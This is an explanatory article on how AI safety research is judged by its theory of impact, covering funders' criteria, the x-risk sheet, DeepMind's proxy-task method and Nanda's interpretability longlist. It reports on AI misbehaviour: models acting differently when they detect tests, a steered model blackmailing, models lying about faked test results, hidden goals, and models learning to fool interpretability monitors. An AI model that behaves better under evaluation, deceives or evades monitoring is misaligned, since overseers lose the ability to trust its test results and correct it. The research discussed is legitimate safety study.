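# Explicit theories of impact as a standard for evaluating AI safety research

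## What a theory of impact is and why safety research is asked for one

A theory of impact is a statement of how a piece of research would, step by step, reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Funders, training programmes and reviewers use these statements to judge AI safety research, and critics attack whole lines of work by disputing the steps in their theories of impact. Many researchers prefer the older name, theory of change, which comes from the evaluation of social programmes.

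Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is its extreme case. Legal thresholds can be much lower. *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Research can have a good route to preventing harms of that size but none to preventing a loss of control, so researchers have to specify in a theory of impact which kind of harm they mean.

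### One project, described twice

In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The rate was this low because the model had become good at noticing tests, and when it noticed one it chose the most ethical action available. A team led by Jack Lindsey then identified a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. This example opens *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains how it now chooses projects.

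Suppose Lindsey's team had told a funder that it studies how a model represents being tested because understanding models makes them safer. That may well be true, but the same reason would fit almost any study of a neural network's insides, and no experimental result could count against it. It also doesn't specify who would use the finding or for what. A company could just as easily give this reason for work that does little or nothing to reduce risk. Critics call this practice safetywashing, after greenwashing.

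DeepMind's team set out the steps linking the same project to its intended impact. Developers need to know how aligned future models are. They can't learn this from tests if models behave differently when tested, so the intermediate goal, which the team calls a "North Star", is to stop models from doing that. Future models aren't available to study, so researchers see whether they can suppress a test-aware behaviour in a current model, which the team calls a proxy task.

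A judge can now assess specific claims. The jump from 0% to 8% suggests that test awareness does spoil the tests, at least for one model. The vector may remove that awareness, or it may disturb the model in some other way that happens to produce bad behaviour. Google DeepMind treats this as the core difficulty, and there is reason to worry, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing back the blackmail that other steering produced. Nobody can know yet whether the method will still work on a much stronger model. Better test data might have served the same purpose with less effort. The team thinks sufficiently realistic data is very hard to make, but a specialist could dispute that.

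The route is also missing a step. It ends at knowing how aligned a model is, but that knowledge doesn't reduce risk until someone delays a release or retrains the model. The vague version is missing the same step, but the omission is much harder to see.

Auditing, as researchers call this kind of check, means examining a trained model for misalignment before or during deployment. It is one of the most popular hoped-for uses of mechanistic interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Lindsey's project used the field's tools for a practical end but explained little, and DeepMind's team does not count it as mechanistic interpretability proper. *Impact stories for model internals*, a workshop exercise from 2023, lists what a route to impact of this kind should specify: how much human understanding the application needs,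 how complete or rigorous the explanation has to be, and whether looking inside the model is essential or prompting and further training would be enough.

How much rigour a method needs depends on how its results will be used. A rough method is useful if it finds something dangerous, but if it finds nothing, its users learn very little unless they searched thoroughly. The 8% result was therefore informative in a way that a second 0% would not have been. A route to impact that ends in deploying a model because its audit was clean needs far better tools than one that ends in catching a problem.

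Researchers can work out a theory of impact after a project has begun. Lindsey's project started as "I wonder what happens if you steer the model towards thinking it's in deployment", and the tidy version came later. This is forward-chaining, or choosing research by following what gives informative results now, without a fixed end use. Backchaining means reasoning backwards from a desired end state to what somebody must do today. Ethan Perez, in *How I select alignment research projects*, describes using both at Anthropic. Sometimes Perez starts from a problem. Other times Perez starts from a technique that seems to be working and figures out what it is for during or after the experiments. Perez expects starting from a technique to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor supplies the direction.

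### The origin in programme evaluation

In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding neighbourhood programmes that tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs all at once, and evaluators had no good way to tell whether any of it worked. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators first lay out the assumptions built into a programme in as much detail as possible, then collect data on each.

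Weiss's example is a course that prepares disadvantaged young people for work, on the theory that they lack skills and work habits and will find jobs if taught both. Weiss broke this theory into fifteen "micro-steps", from young people hearing about the course, through attending and learning, to employers hiring them and the new workers staying on. Any step can fail on its own. Some trainees drop out, and some of the promised jobs never appear. Even the best programmes, by Weiss's account, raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent, and writing down the steps lets an evaluator look for where the others failed to progress. It also makes a rival explanation easier to see. Young people may be out of work because there are few entry-level jobs, in which case teaching them work habits will not do much.

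In another of Weiss's examples, evaluators of stop-smoking programmes count how many participants quit. They do not go on to measure illness and death, because earlier research has settled that quitting improves health. AI safety has no link this firm between an intermediate outcome and the final one. For example, there is no record of past catastrophes to show that a better lie detector lowers the chance of losing control of AI, so a researcher who has built one still has to argue that it does.

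*Applying a Theory of Change Approach* (Connell and Kubisch, 1998) turned Weiss's idea into three tests. A theory of change should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense suggest the activities will lead to the outcome. It should be doable, meaning that the money, people and institutions it needs will be available. And it should be testable, meaning that it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track. A project can pass one test and fail another. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was doable for Anthropic, but would not have been for an outsider with the same idea and no access to the model's internals.

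They advised planners to start from the long-term outcome and work backwards. They reported that people easily agree on the final goal, because it is too broad for anyone to object to, and easily name the first activities, but struggle to specify the steps in between. When asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, people running these programmes commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." A safety proposal that begins with a classifier and ends with humanity's survival has the same difficulty explaining how one leads to the other.

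Connell and Kubisch wanted the theory stated in advance because evaluators and participants are both good at constructing a compelling story afterwards about why things turned out as they did. They also passed on a warning from other evaluators that requiring a strictly articulated theory too early can stifle a programme that is still being developed. Both points come up again in the debate over exploratory research.

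The method has a mixed record in its own field. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published evaluations of this type and found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the programme's theory, though in at least one case the approach identified components the programme did not need. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that programme theory was common and often used simplistically.

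### Why safety research leans on the standard

Connell and Kubisch told sceptics who wanted randomised trials that their programmes aimed at big changes, and that the bigger the change, the less anyone needs a perfect comparison group to believe in it. Safety researchers cannot give the same answer, because their success is a catastrophe that does not happen, and a decade without one looks the same whether the research worked or the danger never existed.

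*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control while delaying AI development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. The 2.9-month figure rests on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured what a month of safety research does to the danger. The figure matters because no policy can meet both limits if the true productivity is below 57% of the assumed value.

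The usual signs of success don't show whether a safety project reduces risk. A firm that sells something useless tends to run out of customers, but a safety project gets no such signal. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman, uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or makes matters worse. The post treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Citations are at best evidence of adoption. Adoption still matters, because technical and policy research lower risk only when governments and others act on them. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, lists this point first among its findings.

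Benchmark scores at least measure the model, but they are a limited guide to how much harm it does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance. Most report a simple pass rate and ignore how bad each failure would be. They also point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does.

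Safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety, and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank the models quite differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three tests of how safely AI agents behave and found that a model near the top of one can be near the bottom of another. This does not make the individual tests worthless, since they may be measuring different real things. Many also partly track general capability, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing*. Claiming that work raises safety scores is therefore a poor substitute for saying which danger it reduces and how.

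Showing that a method works does not establish its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the research and what would have happened without it. In the forum thread *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, which asked for work that had actually reduced existential risk, one reply said that an effective algorithm would probably have been found later anyway. If so, the researcher's contribution is the time gained, plus whatever others built on the algorithm in the meantime. If a second team was three months behind Lindsey's, the project gained three months. That might matter a lot if a dangerous model would have shipped during that time, or it might matter very little.

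When measurement fails, other sciences fall back on expert opinion, which also helps in AI safety research, within limits. Much alignment research looks like normal science, but some of it may be unusually hard to evaluate even for specialists, according to *Can we safely automate alignment research*. A written theory of impact gives those specialists smaller claims to disagree about. They can test some of these claims this year, though not the last one.

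### Disclosure, threshold and ranking

People who say that safety research "needs a theory of impact" may be asking for quite different things.

The mildest version of the standard requires only that researchers state a route to impact, whatever its quality. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) does this for the field by listing a short "theory of change" for each research agenda, along with the people involved and a rough estimate of their number. In the entry for DeepMind's style of interpretability, the route is to apply the field's skills to concrete problems, develop monitoring and control tools, and through them affect safety problems such as hidden goals. Disclosure excludes nobody, and it lets readers criticize a route they may find thin.

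A threshold is stricter because it rules out support for work with no plausible route to impact. The essay *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* applies one to its author's own work. A plan has to help either with building superintelligent AI safely or with preventing someone from building it unsafely, and it needs at least one concrete story of how. The story may be improbable, as detailed stories are, but being unable to come up with any is a bad sign. One of the worked examples is a job testing models for biological risk at an AI company. Writing out the steps shows that the job depends on a reasonable chance that the company would slow down or add safeguards because of the results. Someone who doubts that should probably work elsewhere.

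Ranking means choosing the better route over the worse, which a pass-or-fail threshold cannot do. The same essay illustrates this with a plan to talk to friends and family about extinction risk. The plan passes the threshold because friends are voters, voters influence politicians, and politicians make treaties. Deciding whether it is better than writing to a legislator takes some estimate of how likely each route is to work, how much it would achieve, and who else is already working on it. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) invites readers to try a crude version by scoring each route out of ten.

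An objection can be strong against one of these demands and weak against another. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. This is a serious objection to a threshold, which might have turned both away, but a weak one to disclosure, since Darwin could have written "I don't know yet" and kept working. DeepMind's own rule falls between the two. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and must then find a task that tests what they have learned, or move on.

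Doubts about made-up numbers count against ranking proposals by their theories of impact, but hardly affect disclosure or filtering. The complaint that applicants will write whatever they think the funder wants applies to all three uses. A funder who filters or ranks proposals by their stated routes to impact relies on the same statements that disclosure asks for, and applicants' funding then depends on what they write.

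## How to write a theory of impact as a chain of steps

### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced the "x-risk sheet", an early attempt to give AI safety researchers a standard set of questions about impact. The sheet has fifteen questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. The paper gives a reason for each question and includes completed sheets for five existing papers as examples.

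Researchers start with the broadest question, "How is this work intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems?" Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest including likely objections in the answer, or what it would take to change the researcher's mind. Researchers then list the dangers that the work affects directly, such as deceptive or power-seeking AI, and the background conditions that it affects indirectly, such as the cost of adding a safety feature or a company's attitude to safety. Finally, they describe a future scenario in which the work prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. If they can't think of one, they may describe a scenario in which the work is merely very useful. Readers can learn a good deal about a project from whether its researchers had to use this weaker scenario.

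A tick in any of the next four boxes is a bad sign. Researchers tick them if their results are fragile, if no system could ever do the task much better than people, if the approach relies on hand-built features or on people being reliable, or if it greatly reduces capability or profit. Another six questions are about whether the work speeds up AI in general. Researchers have to explain why it improves safety more than capability, and name one way it might bring the danger closer. They also tick a box if, for example, the work helps with planning or efficiency, or if the skill they are improving correlates with general intelligence in humans. Researchers can use the last question to add anything else.

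One of the filled-out sheets covers adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a powerful AI pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want will find the measure's flaws much as an attacker would, so a measure that withstands attack is safer. But adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. In the part of the sheet about capabilities, they count this in the method's favour, because a method that makes models worse does little to speed up AI. In the earlier part, they tick the warning box for the same reason, and add that most real image classifiers do without adversarial training because of these drawbacks. They hope that further research will reduce them.

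The sheet was for disclosure only. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave no scoring rule and cautioned that no single answer settles whether a paper matters for existential risk.

### What funders and training programmes ask for

Funders ask for far less. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, listed "theory of change" as the first criterion in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It wanted "a plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity" of global catastrophic risks, and it also asked, "Are the proposed activities to be funded justified by this theory of change?" This second question is easy to overlook. An applicant can have a sound argument that governments should inspect advanced models and still request money for a conference that would not make inspections more likely.

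Coefficient Giving judges applications as a whole, so a good theory of change can't make up for a bad project. But at the first stage, where it suggests applicants spend no more than an hour on the form, staff mainly assess theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish how much each of these counts.

For technical research, Open Philanthropy wrote part of the route itself. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety, which closed in 2025, described two scenarios that worried its staff. In one, AI agents of roughly human ability do most office work, hold real influence, and have picked up goals that their developers never intended. In the other, AI is far beyond human ability and the methods that kept earlier systems safe have stopped working. Staff told applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to these scenarios. They also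 listed 21 research areas, and said they had favoured areas their evaluators knew well. Applicants who chose a listed area could take the last steps of the route largely as given, which helped because the first stage allowed only 300 words in total. It is also not public whether anyone scored the connection to the scenarios.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025 and expects to write further calls, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The funder also takes applications on a rolling basis for training programmes, events and other field-building work.

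The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to making the route to impact decisive. It leads the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team can deliver. Under actionability, applicants have to outline "pathways for impact", such as how they will publish their findings, pass them to the people who need them or see them put to use. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that applications had to pass all five criteria, so in principle an application could fail because it lacked a pathway. Some other funders in the coalition could add their own scoring methods, which are not public.

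In practice the test may be easier to pass than it sounds. The first-stage form had no separate box for the pathway, so applicants had to fit it into the 500 words on the problem or the 500 on deliverables. The wording also mostly concerns getting findings to people. An applicant could promise a paper and a briefing for regulators without explaining what the regulators would do with it, although the relevance criterion would exclude a project that had nothing to do with alignment. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now lists applications as closed, with no similar programme likely in 2026.

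Less is public about the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, often to individuals. An older version of its application form described the kinds of project it wanted, such as spending a few months on an open problem in alignment and producing some blog posts. The fund promised an updated form for its first round of 2025. It has not published how much its managers care about an applicant's stated route to impact. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related but separate fund, is clearer. Its *Our grantmaking process* lists theory of change first among the factors. A clear route is not required, though, because the grantmakers will also support a project with a vaguer case if they think the project is good enough.

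The longest answer is written for MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. About a month in, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, each scholar writes a research plan. The plan must include a "plausible AGI threat model" (a specific account of how advanced AI could cause harm) or a risk factor (something that makes harm more likely). Scholars also explain "how your project might plausibly contribute to reducing the risk", how it might fail, and why they chose it. MATS expects the plan to take five to eight hours to write, and it guides the scholar's work for the rest of the programme.

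MATS had former scholars grade these plans for the winter 2023–24 programme, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Scholars write the plans after they arrive, so the grades can't affect who gets in. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and the first stage of the application covered background, experience, motivation and choice of research track, according to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* A good plan may help a scholar win a place in the four-month extension, but it is unclear how much. Scholars in the winter programme thought they had improved at constructing theories of change by 1.25 points out of ten, slightly less than they had improved in research taste or technical skill. These are their own estimates, so they show little more than that the scholars did not find the skill easy to learn.

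### Six questions

Nobody above asks for the complete route in one place, though between them they ask for most of it. A writer can cover it with six questions:

1. What harm could happen, and how?
2. What result would the research produce?
3. Who would use that result?
4. What would they do differently because of it?
5. Why would that make the harm less likely or less severe?
6. What would happen without the work?

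Another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheets, on Outlier Exposure, is a useful exercise. Outlier Exposure is a simple method that takes little compute and improves anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag inputs unlike the ones they normally see. Training a detector on a wide variety of real anomalies also makes it better at spotting kinds it wasn't trained on.

For the harm, Hendrycks and Mazeika list emergent goals, unforeseeable shocks, AIs colluding with one another and malicious use. These are too much for one chain, because a program that detects a customer's strange questions about pathogens may be bad at detecting collusion between two models. Their future scenario is easier to work with. In it, weapons capable of mass killing become fairly easy to obtain, a malicious person seeks one, and a detector flags the suspicious activity in time.

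The result is clear enough, since they have the method and measured the improvement. A project that hasn't started has to consider several possible results, including disappointing ones. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving suggests asking whether any of the most plausible outcomes "would have concrete implications for strategy or ...". If a researcher would recommend the same thing whatever the experiment showed, the experiment is not part of the route to impact.

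The sheet gives little detail about the user. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention "operators and oversight mechanisms", which could be almost anyone. In the weapons scenario, the operator might be the company whose model the person is consulting, or a police force. The company can refuse service within seconds but sees only its own customers, while the police can look across many sources but need grounds to act. Coefficient Giving expects good research projects to have a specific audience in mind. A job title is usually specific enough, but "policymakers" and "the field" are too broad.

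How the user would act differently depends on things the researcher may not have measured. An alert changes nothing unless somebody responds to it, and people stop responding when most alerts are false. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this alarm fatigue and expect better detectors to reduce it. So the relevant accuracy figure for this chain is the number of false alarms a real team would receive each week, which the researcher can measure.

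For the fifth question, they borrow a formula from the study of industrial accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact, so the formula isn't meant for calculating a probability. In a chemical plant, managers reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from a town, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In AI, by their account, alignment research makes the model less hazardous, monitoring (which includes anomaly detection) reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability to attacks and surprises. A writer who can't decide which of the three a project changes probably hasn't finished the previous step.

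The answer to the fifth question can also switch between benefit and harm depending on who uses the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an authoritarian government could use better anomaly detectors to entrench itself, perhaps permanently, though they think the benefits outweigh this risk. Still, if a researcher doesn't specify the user, it is unclear whether the work helps.

The last question has several versions, and people mix them up. In AISI's *Grants*, the smaller Challenge Fund requires research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". An applicant can pass that test even if another lab is about to publish the same thing. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a future AI as capable as a human would make the work obsolete. Another version is whether an existing method would do the same job. The two concede that a monitor trained on known examples beats an anomaly detector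 for some dangerous behaviour, but argue that there will always be dangers for which nobody has examples.

The same six questions work on statements that other people have written, such as the theories of change in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its entry for pragmatic interpretability, Google DeepMind's approach, looks roughly like this:

- **Summary:** tackle concrete, safety-critical problems with lightweight tools and feedback from proxy tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.
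- **Theory of change:** by working on concrete problems, researchers can "rapidly develop monitoring and control tools" with an immediate, measurable effect on issues such as hidden goals or emergent misalignment.
- **General approach:** cognitive.
- **Some names:** Lee Sharkey, Been Kim, Neel Nanda and others.
- **Estimated full-time researchers:** 30–60.
- **Outputs:** a list of publications, starting with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

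Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* entry therefore includes a harm, at least in outline, and a result, but no user and no decision that the tools would change. It also omits the counterfactual, though the headcount helps in estimating it. If 30 to 60 people already work on something, one more person is less likely to be the reason it gets done than if only two did. These omissions are fine in a one-sentence entry meant for browsing but would be a failing in a grant application.

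Hendrycks and Mazeika object to chains as such. Accident investigators used to work backwards from a failure to its root cause. The two say this approach left out much of what makes systems dangerous, including commercial pressure, poor safety culture and feedback between problems. They argue that requiring every researcher to show a direct link to a specific failure repeats the mistake, because it rewards simple stories and excludes work whose effects are remote or spread out.

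This is a good reason not to insist on a direct link, but it is a weaker objection to the six questions. Many indirect effects still depend on somebody's decision. Because Outlier Exposure takes few resources, for instance, developers who would have skipped anomaly detection might include it, and that is a chain with a user and an action, repeated at many companies. Loops are harder to write as a chain. A benchmark may attract researchers to a neglected problem, their papers may make the problem respectable, and that may attract more researchers. Writing this as a straight line omits the feedback and makes the process look more orderly than it is. It is better to describe the loop and say what would show that it had started, such as papers from groups new to the problem.

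### North Stars and proxy tasks

Researchers usually can't study the thing that matters, because it is an AI that nobody has built yet. The procedure so far assumes that they can. Google DeepMind's interpretability team addresses this problem with North Stars and proxy tasks. It adopted them as part of a broader change of direction, which it attributed to new opportunities in more capable models and disappointment with earlier methods.

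The team picks its North Star from the problems that must be solved for a theory of change to work. One theory can therefore lead to several North Stars, each with its own proxy task on a current model. Suppose the aim is to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. One North Star would be identifying hidden goals in powerful models. A suitable proxy task is for one group of researchers to train a model to have a secret goal and for another group to try to find it. Another North Star would be detecting deception, and its proxy task might be catching current models in lies they already tell, such as denying that they faked the results of a software test.

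To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the North Star. If not, you need a different task. Answering this before the experiment takes some honesty, because the task is convenient and the results are likely to be good. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every model that lies strategically. A researcher who had asked beforehand what a high score would prove might have noticed that the benchmark didn't test for strategic lies.

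The team also acknowledges weaknesses in proxies it likes. In the best-known study of hidden goals, the researchers looking for the goal had access to training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious. Some of the winning methods therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and the team doubts that they would work on a real schemer. It still considers the study valuable. On lie detection, it thinks a researcher could reasonably wait until somebody finds better natural examples of lying.

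Researchers can make a proxy more like the future by adding conditions to it. In one project the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns from training data that contain a misleading cue nobody can remove. For example, a highly capable model might notice hints that it is in training. The researchers could easily have removed the cue from their own small dataset, so they put it in every example and forbade themselves to change the data. They then tried to stop the model from learning the cue. Similarly, researchers preparing for an AI whose outputs are too advanced for people to follow can agree not to read a current model's outputs and to show them only to a weaker model.

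Of the three levels, the theory of change normally lasts for the whole project. Researchers may refine the North Star, and they may replace the proxy task whenever it stops tracking the goal. The wording of a North Star can affect which methods researchers consider. The team's written version of its main example is to stop models from acting differently when tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, phrased it as "make models believe they are not being tested". Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test would achieve the first goal but do nothing for the second, so someone who wrote down only Nanda's version might never consider it.

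This method covers the research itself better than the six questions do. It requires a researcher to explain how a current experiment bears on future models, which most application forms don't. It gives less guidance on who will use the result and what they will do, perhaps because a team inside an AI company can assume that its colleagues will use it.

### The Sonnet 4.5 example as a chain

The main example in Google DeepMind's essay is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour went from 0% to about 8% once Lindsey's team had suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The harm is that a developer releases a model which behaves well under test and badly in use. To get from the experiment to less of that harm, each of the following has to be true:

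| Step | Support from the result | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests gave false reassurance because the model recognised them | Good: 0% became about 8% | How much misbehaviour the tests still miss |
| Steering suppresses the recognition | Fair: it worked in part | Whether the model was recognising tests or just fiction |
| With recognition suppressed, the model behaves as it would in real use | Weak | Whether the steering itself caused the misbehaviour |
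| The method also works on much more capable models | Indirect: Sonnet 4.5 was among the best stand-ins available | Nearly everything |
| Auditors use the method before a release | Good: Anthropic's did | Whether other developers would |
| The developer changes its plans because of what they find | None | Everything |
| Nobody would have done this anyway | None | How soon somebody else would have |

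DeepMind's team raises a concern about the third step in a footnote. Lindsey's team made its steering vector by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. A vector made this way may contain concepts related to misbehaviour as well as the idea of being tested. If so, subtracting it could have produced misbehaviour in a model that would never have misbehaved without the steering. DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important confounder to check for.

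If it did happen, the first step loses most of its support too. The 0% might then have been an accurate result that looked suspicious only because the model also happened to notice the tests. Two of the steps depend on the same number, though the table makes them look separate. This is common in chains built around a single striking experiment, and is worth checking for whenever the same finding appears in more than one row.

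To test for the confounder, researchers could subtract unrelated vectors of the same strength and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much, which would suggest that steering simply disrupts the model. A harder test needs a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Researchers can create one by training an openly available model on invented documents so that it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. If steering then brings out only the behaviour they planted, they have some reason to trust the method on a model like Sonnet, whose behaviour outside tests nobody knows.

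The choice of proxy task also matters here. The task is to suppress the model's awareness of tests, and researchers then measure the rate of misbehaviour. Aiming directly for a higher rate would be a bad mistake. The vectors differed in how much blackmail they brought out, and Lindsey's team had to explore further to understand why. A team that kept whichever vector produced the most blackmail would be selecting for the side effect that DeepMind's team warns about.

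Even if the third step holds, the result supports only the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested. That may be enough for an auditor deciding whether to believe a clean result, but 8% is not the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Because the suppression was only partial, the true rate on these tests could be higher. DeepMind's team also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, and if customers rarely create similar situations, the rate in real use could be much lower.

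The step about more capable models depends on how well the proxy represents them. DeepMind's team argues that trying methods on the most test-aware model available is one of the best ways to predict which will work later, and that before 2025 there was hardly any test-aware behaviour to practise on. This is a fair argument for choosing the project, but it doesn't make success on later models likely. A stronger model might represent the idea of a test in a more scattered way, or notice the steering, and no experiment on Sonnet 4.5 can rule this out.

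The next two steps show that some steps in a real chain can be better supported than others. Lindsey's team did this work as part of an audit before release, so the result certainly had a user, but DeepMind's team describes no decision at Anthropic that depended on the 8%. Somebody proposing to repeat the work could fill this gap fairly easily by asking the people who approve releases, before the audit, what rate would make them delay a release.

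The last row is harder to fill in than it looks. DeepMind's team can't think of a method it expects to do better than steering, and notes that models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy ways of making tests more realistic. So there may have been no good substitute for the method. But the method needs only one pair of prompts, so a colleague could have tried it in an afternoon, while very few people outside Anthropic had the access to try it. The counterfactual impact of Lindsey's team therefore depends mostly on how likely somebody else inside the company was to have the same idea before the release date.

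## The published lists for interpretability

Explaining how one audit of Sonnet 4.5 might reduce risk took seven steps, but most published theories of impact for interpretability are only a sentence or two long because researchers usually present them in lists. The best-known list is *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda posted in 2022 while working at Anthropic.

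### Nanda's longlist

Nanda says he wrote the post in one to three hours. He wanted to think more clearly about why his field mattered, so he collected the arguments he had heard for it. Several came from an earlier post by Evan Hubinger on the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda warned that he hadn't thought hard about the categories and that some overlapped.

Nanda introduces his list as 19 arguments, but it has 20. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, numbers all 20 and disputes most of them. Nanda credits the last argument to Tao Lin. It is about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal knowledge that nobody can train it to report. A discussion group that rated the list scored only the first 19, so Nanda probably added the twentieth later without changing the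 introduction.

The entries fall into roughly five groups, according to what each one relies on. The numbers are their places in the discussion group's ranking.

| What the route relies on | Entries |
|---|---|
| Better safety research | Force-multiplier on alignment research (1); evidence for or against threat models (4); training AIs to interpret other AIs (9) |
| Checking models | Auditing for deception (2); auditing a finished model (3); auditing a training run (10) |
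| Changing training | Informed oversight (5); intervening on training (6); improving human feedback (8); interpretability tools in the loss function (13); eliciting latent knowledge (unrated) |
| Persuading or coordinating people | Norm setting (12); a culture of understanding models (14); a culture that notices how little it understands (16); enabling regulation (18); enabling coordination (19) |
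| General understanding | Better prediction of future systems (7); forecasting discontinuities (11); "epistemic learned helplessness" (15); microscope AI (17) |

The force-multiplier entry starts from the idea that "we can analyse a model to see why it gives misaligned answers". The analysis tells researchers more than the answers alone would, so their other alignment work should go faster.

In the entry on auditing, developers "only deploy if we're confident it's safe". Nanda calls this a mulligan, golf's word for a free second shot. Auditing for deception requires less progress in interpretability. It might work even if researchers could only look at random bits of a model and recognise what they do, so Nanda offers it in case interpretability turns out harder than he hopes.

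Some routes change how models are trained. One is to improve human feedback so that models learn to "do the right things for the right reasons". Another is to put an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that a model can't learn to fool it. In the modest version, a model could fool it, but only with difficulty, so training would tend to favour an honest model.

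In the coordination entry, interpretability makes it easier for AI developers to trust each other by letting them interpret each other's systems. In one of the two cultural entries, it helps by making ignorance more obvious. Nanda borrows an analogy from Olah to explain this. Somebody who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not see why a bigger bridge would be a worry. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure properly, they notice when nobody has done that for a bridge.

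The group on general understanding includes microscope AI, in which people train a system to do a complex task, work out how it does it, and then do the task themselves without deploying the system. It also includes an entry titled "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?", where Nanda argues that it's hard to imagine a world in which understanding black-box systems doesn't help. This is an objection to requiring a theory of impact at all, but Nanda still listed it, and the people rating the list gave it a score.

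### What the ratings show

Nanda ran the small discussion group himself, and its members scored each argument out of ten. The argument that interpretability is a force-multiplier on alignment research ranked first, and the argument that it enables coordination ranked last. None of the five entries about persuading or coordinating people ranked above twelfth.

The fourth-place entry, on evidence for threat models, includes two arguments about persuasion: that real examples of misalignment would convince sceptics to work on the problem, and that they would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. If Nanda had listed these separately, the ranking might have looked quite different, so it is weak evidence that the group saw little value in persuasion.

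He described the scores as "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and told readers not to take them seriously. It's also unclear what a score out of ten measures. A participant could reasonably give microscope AI a nine for how much it would help and a two for how likely it is to work. Even the highest-scoring entry is hard to interpret, since speeding up alignment research reduces risk only if that research has a workable way to reduce risk.

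The exercise was better at revealing disagreement. Auditing a finished model came third but was the most disputed of the highly rated entries. Nanda was much more hopeful about it than others in the group, and more doubtful about using interpretability tools during training. He reasoned that a model normally gets no feedback on how its internal activity looks to an interpretability tool, so it might learn to produce flawless outputs without learning to disguise that activity. Training against the tool would supply that feedback.

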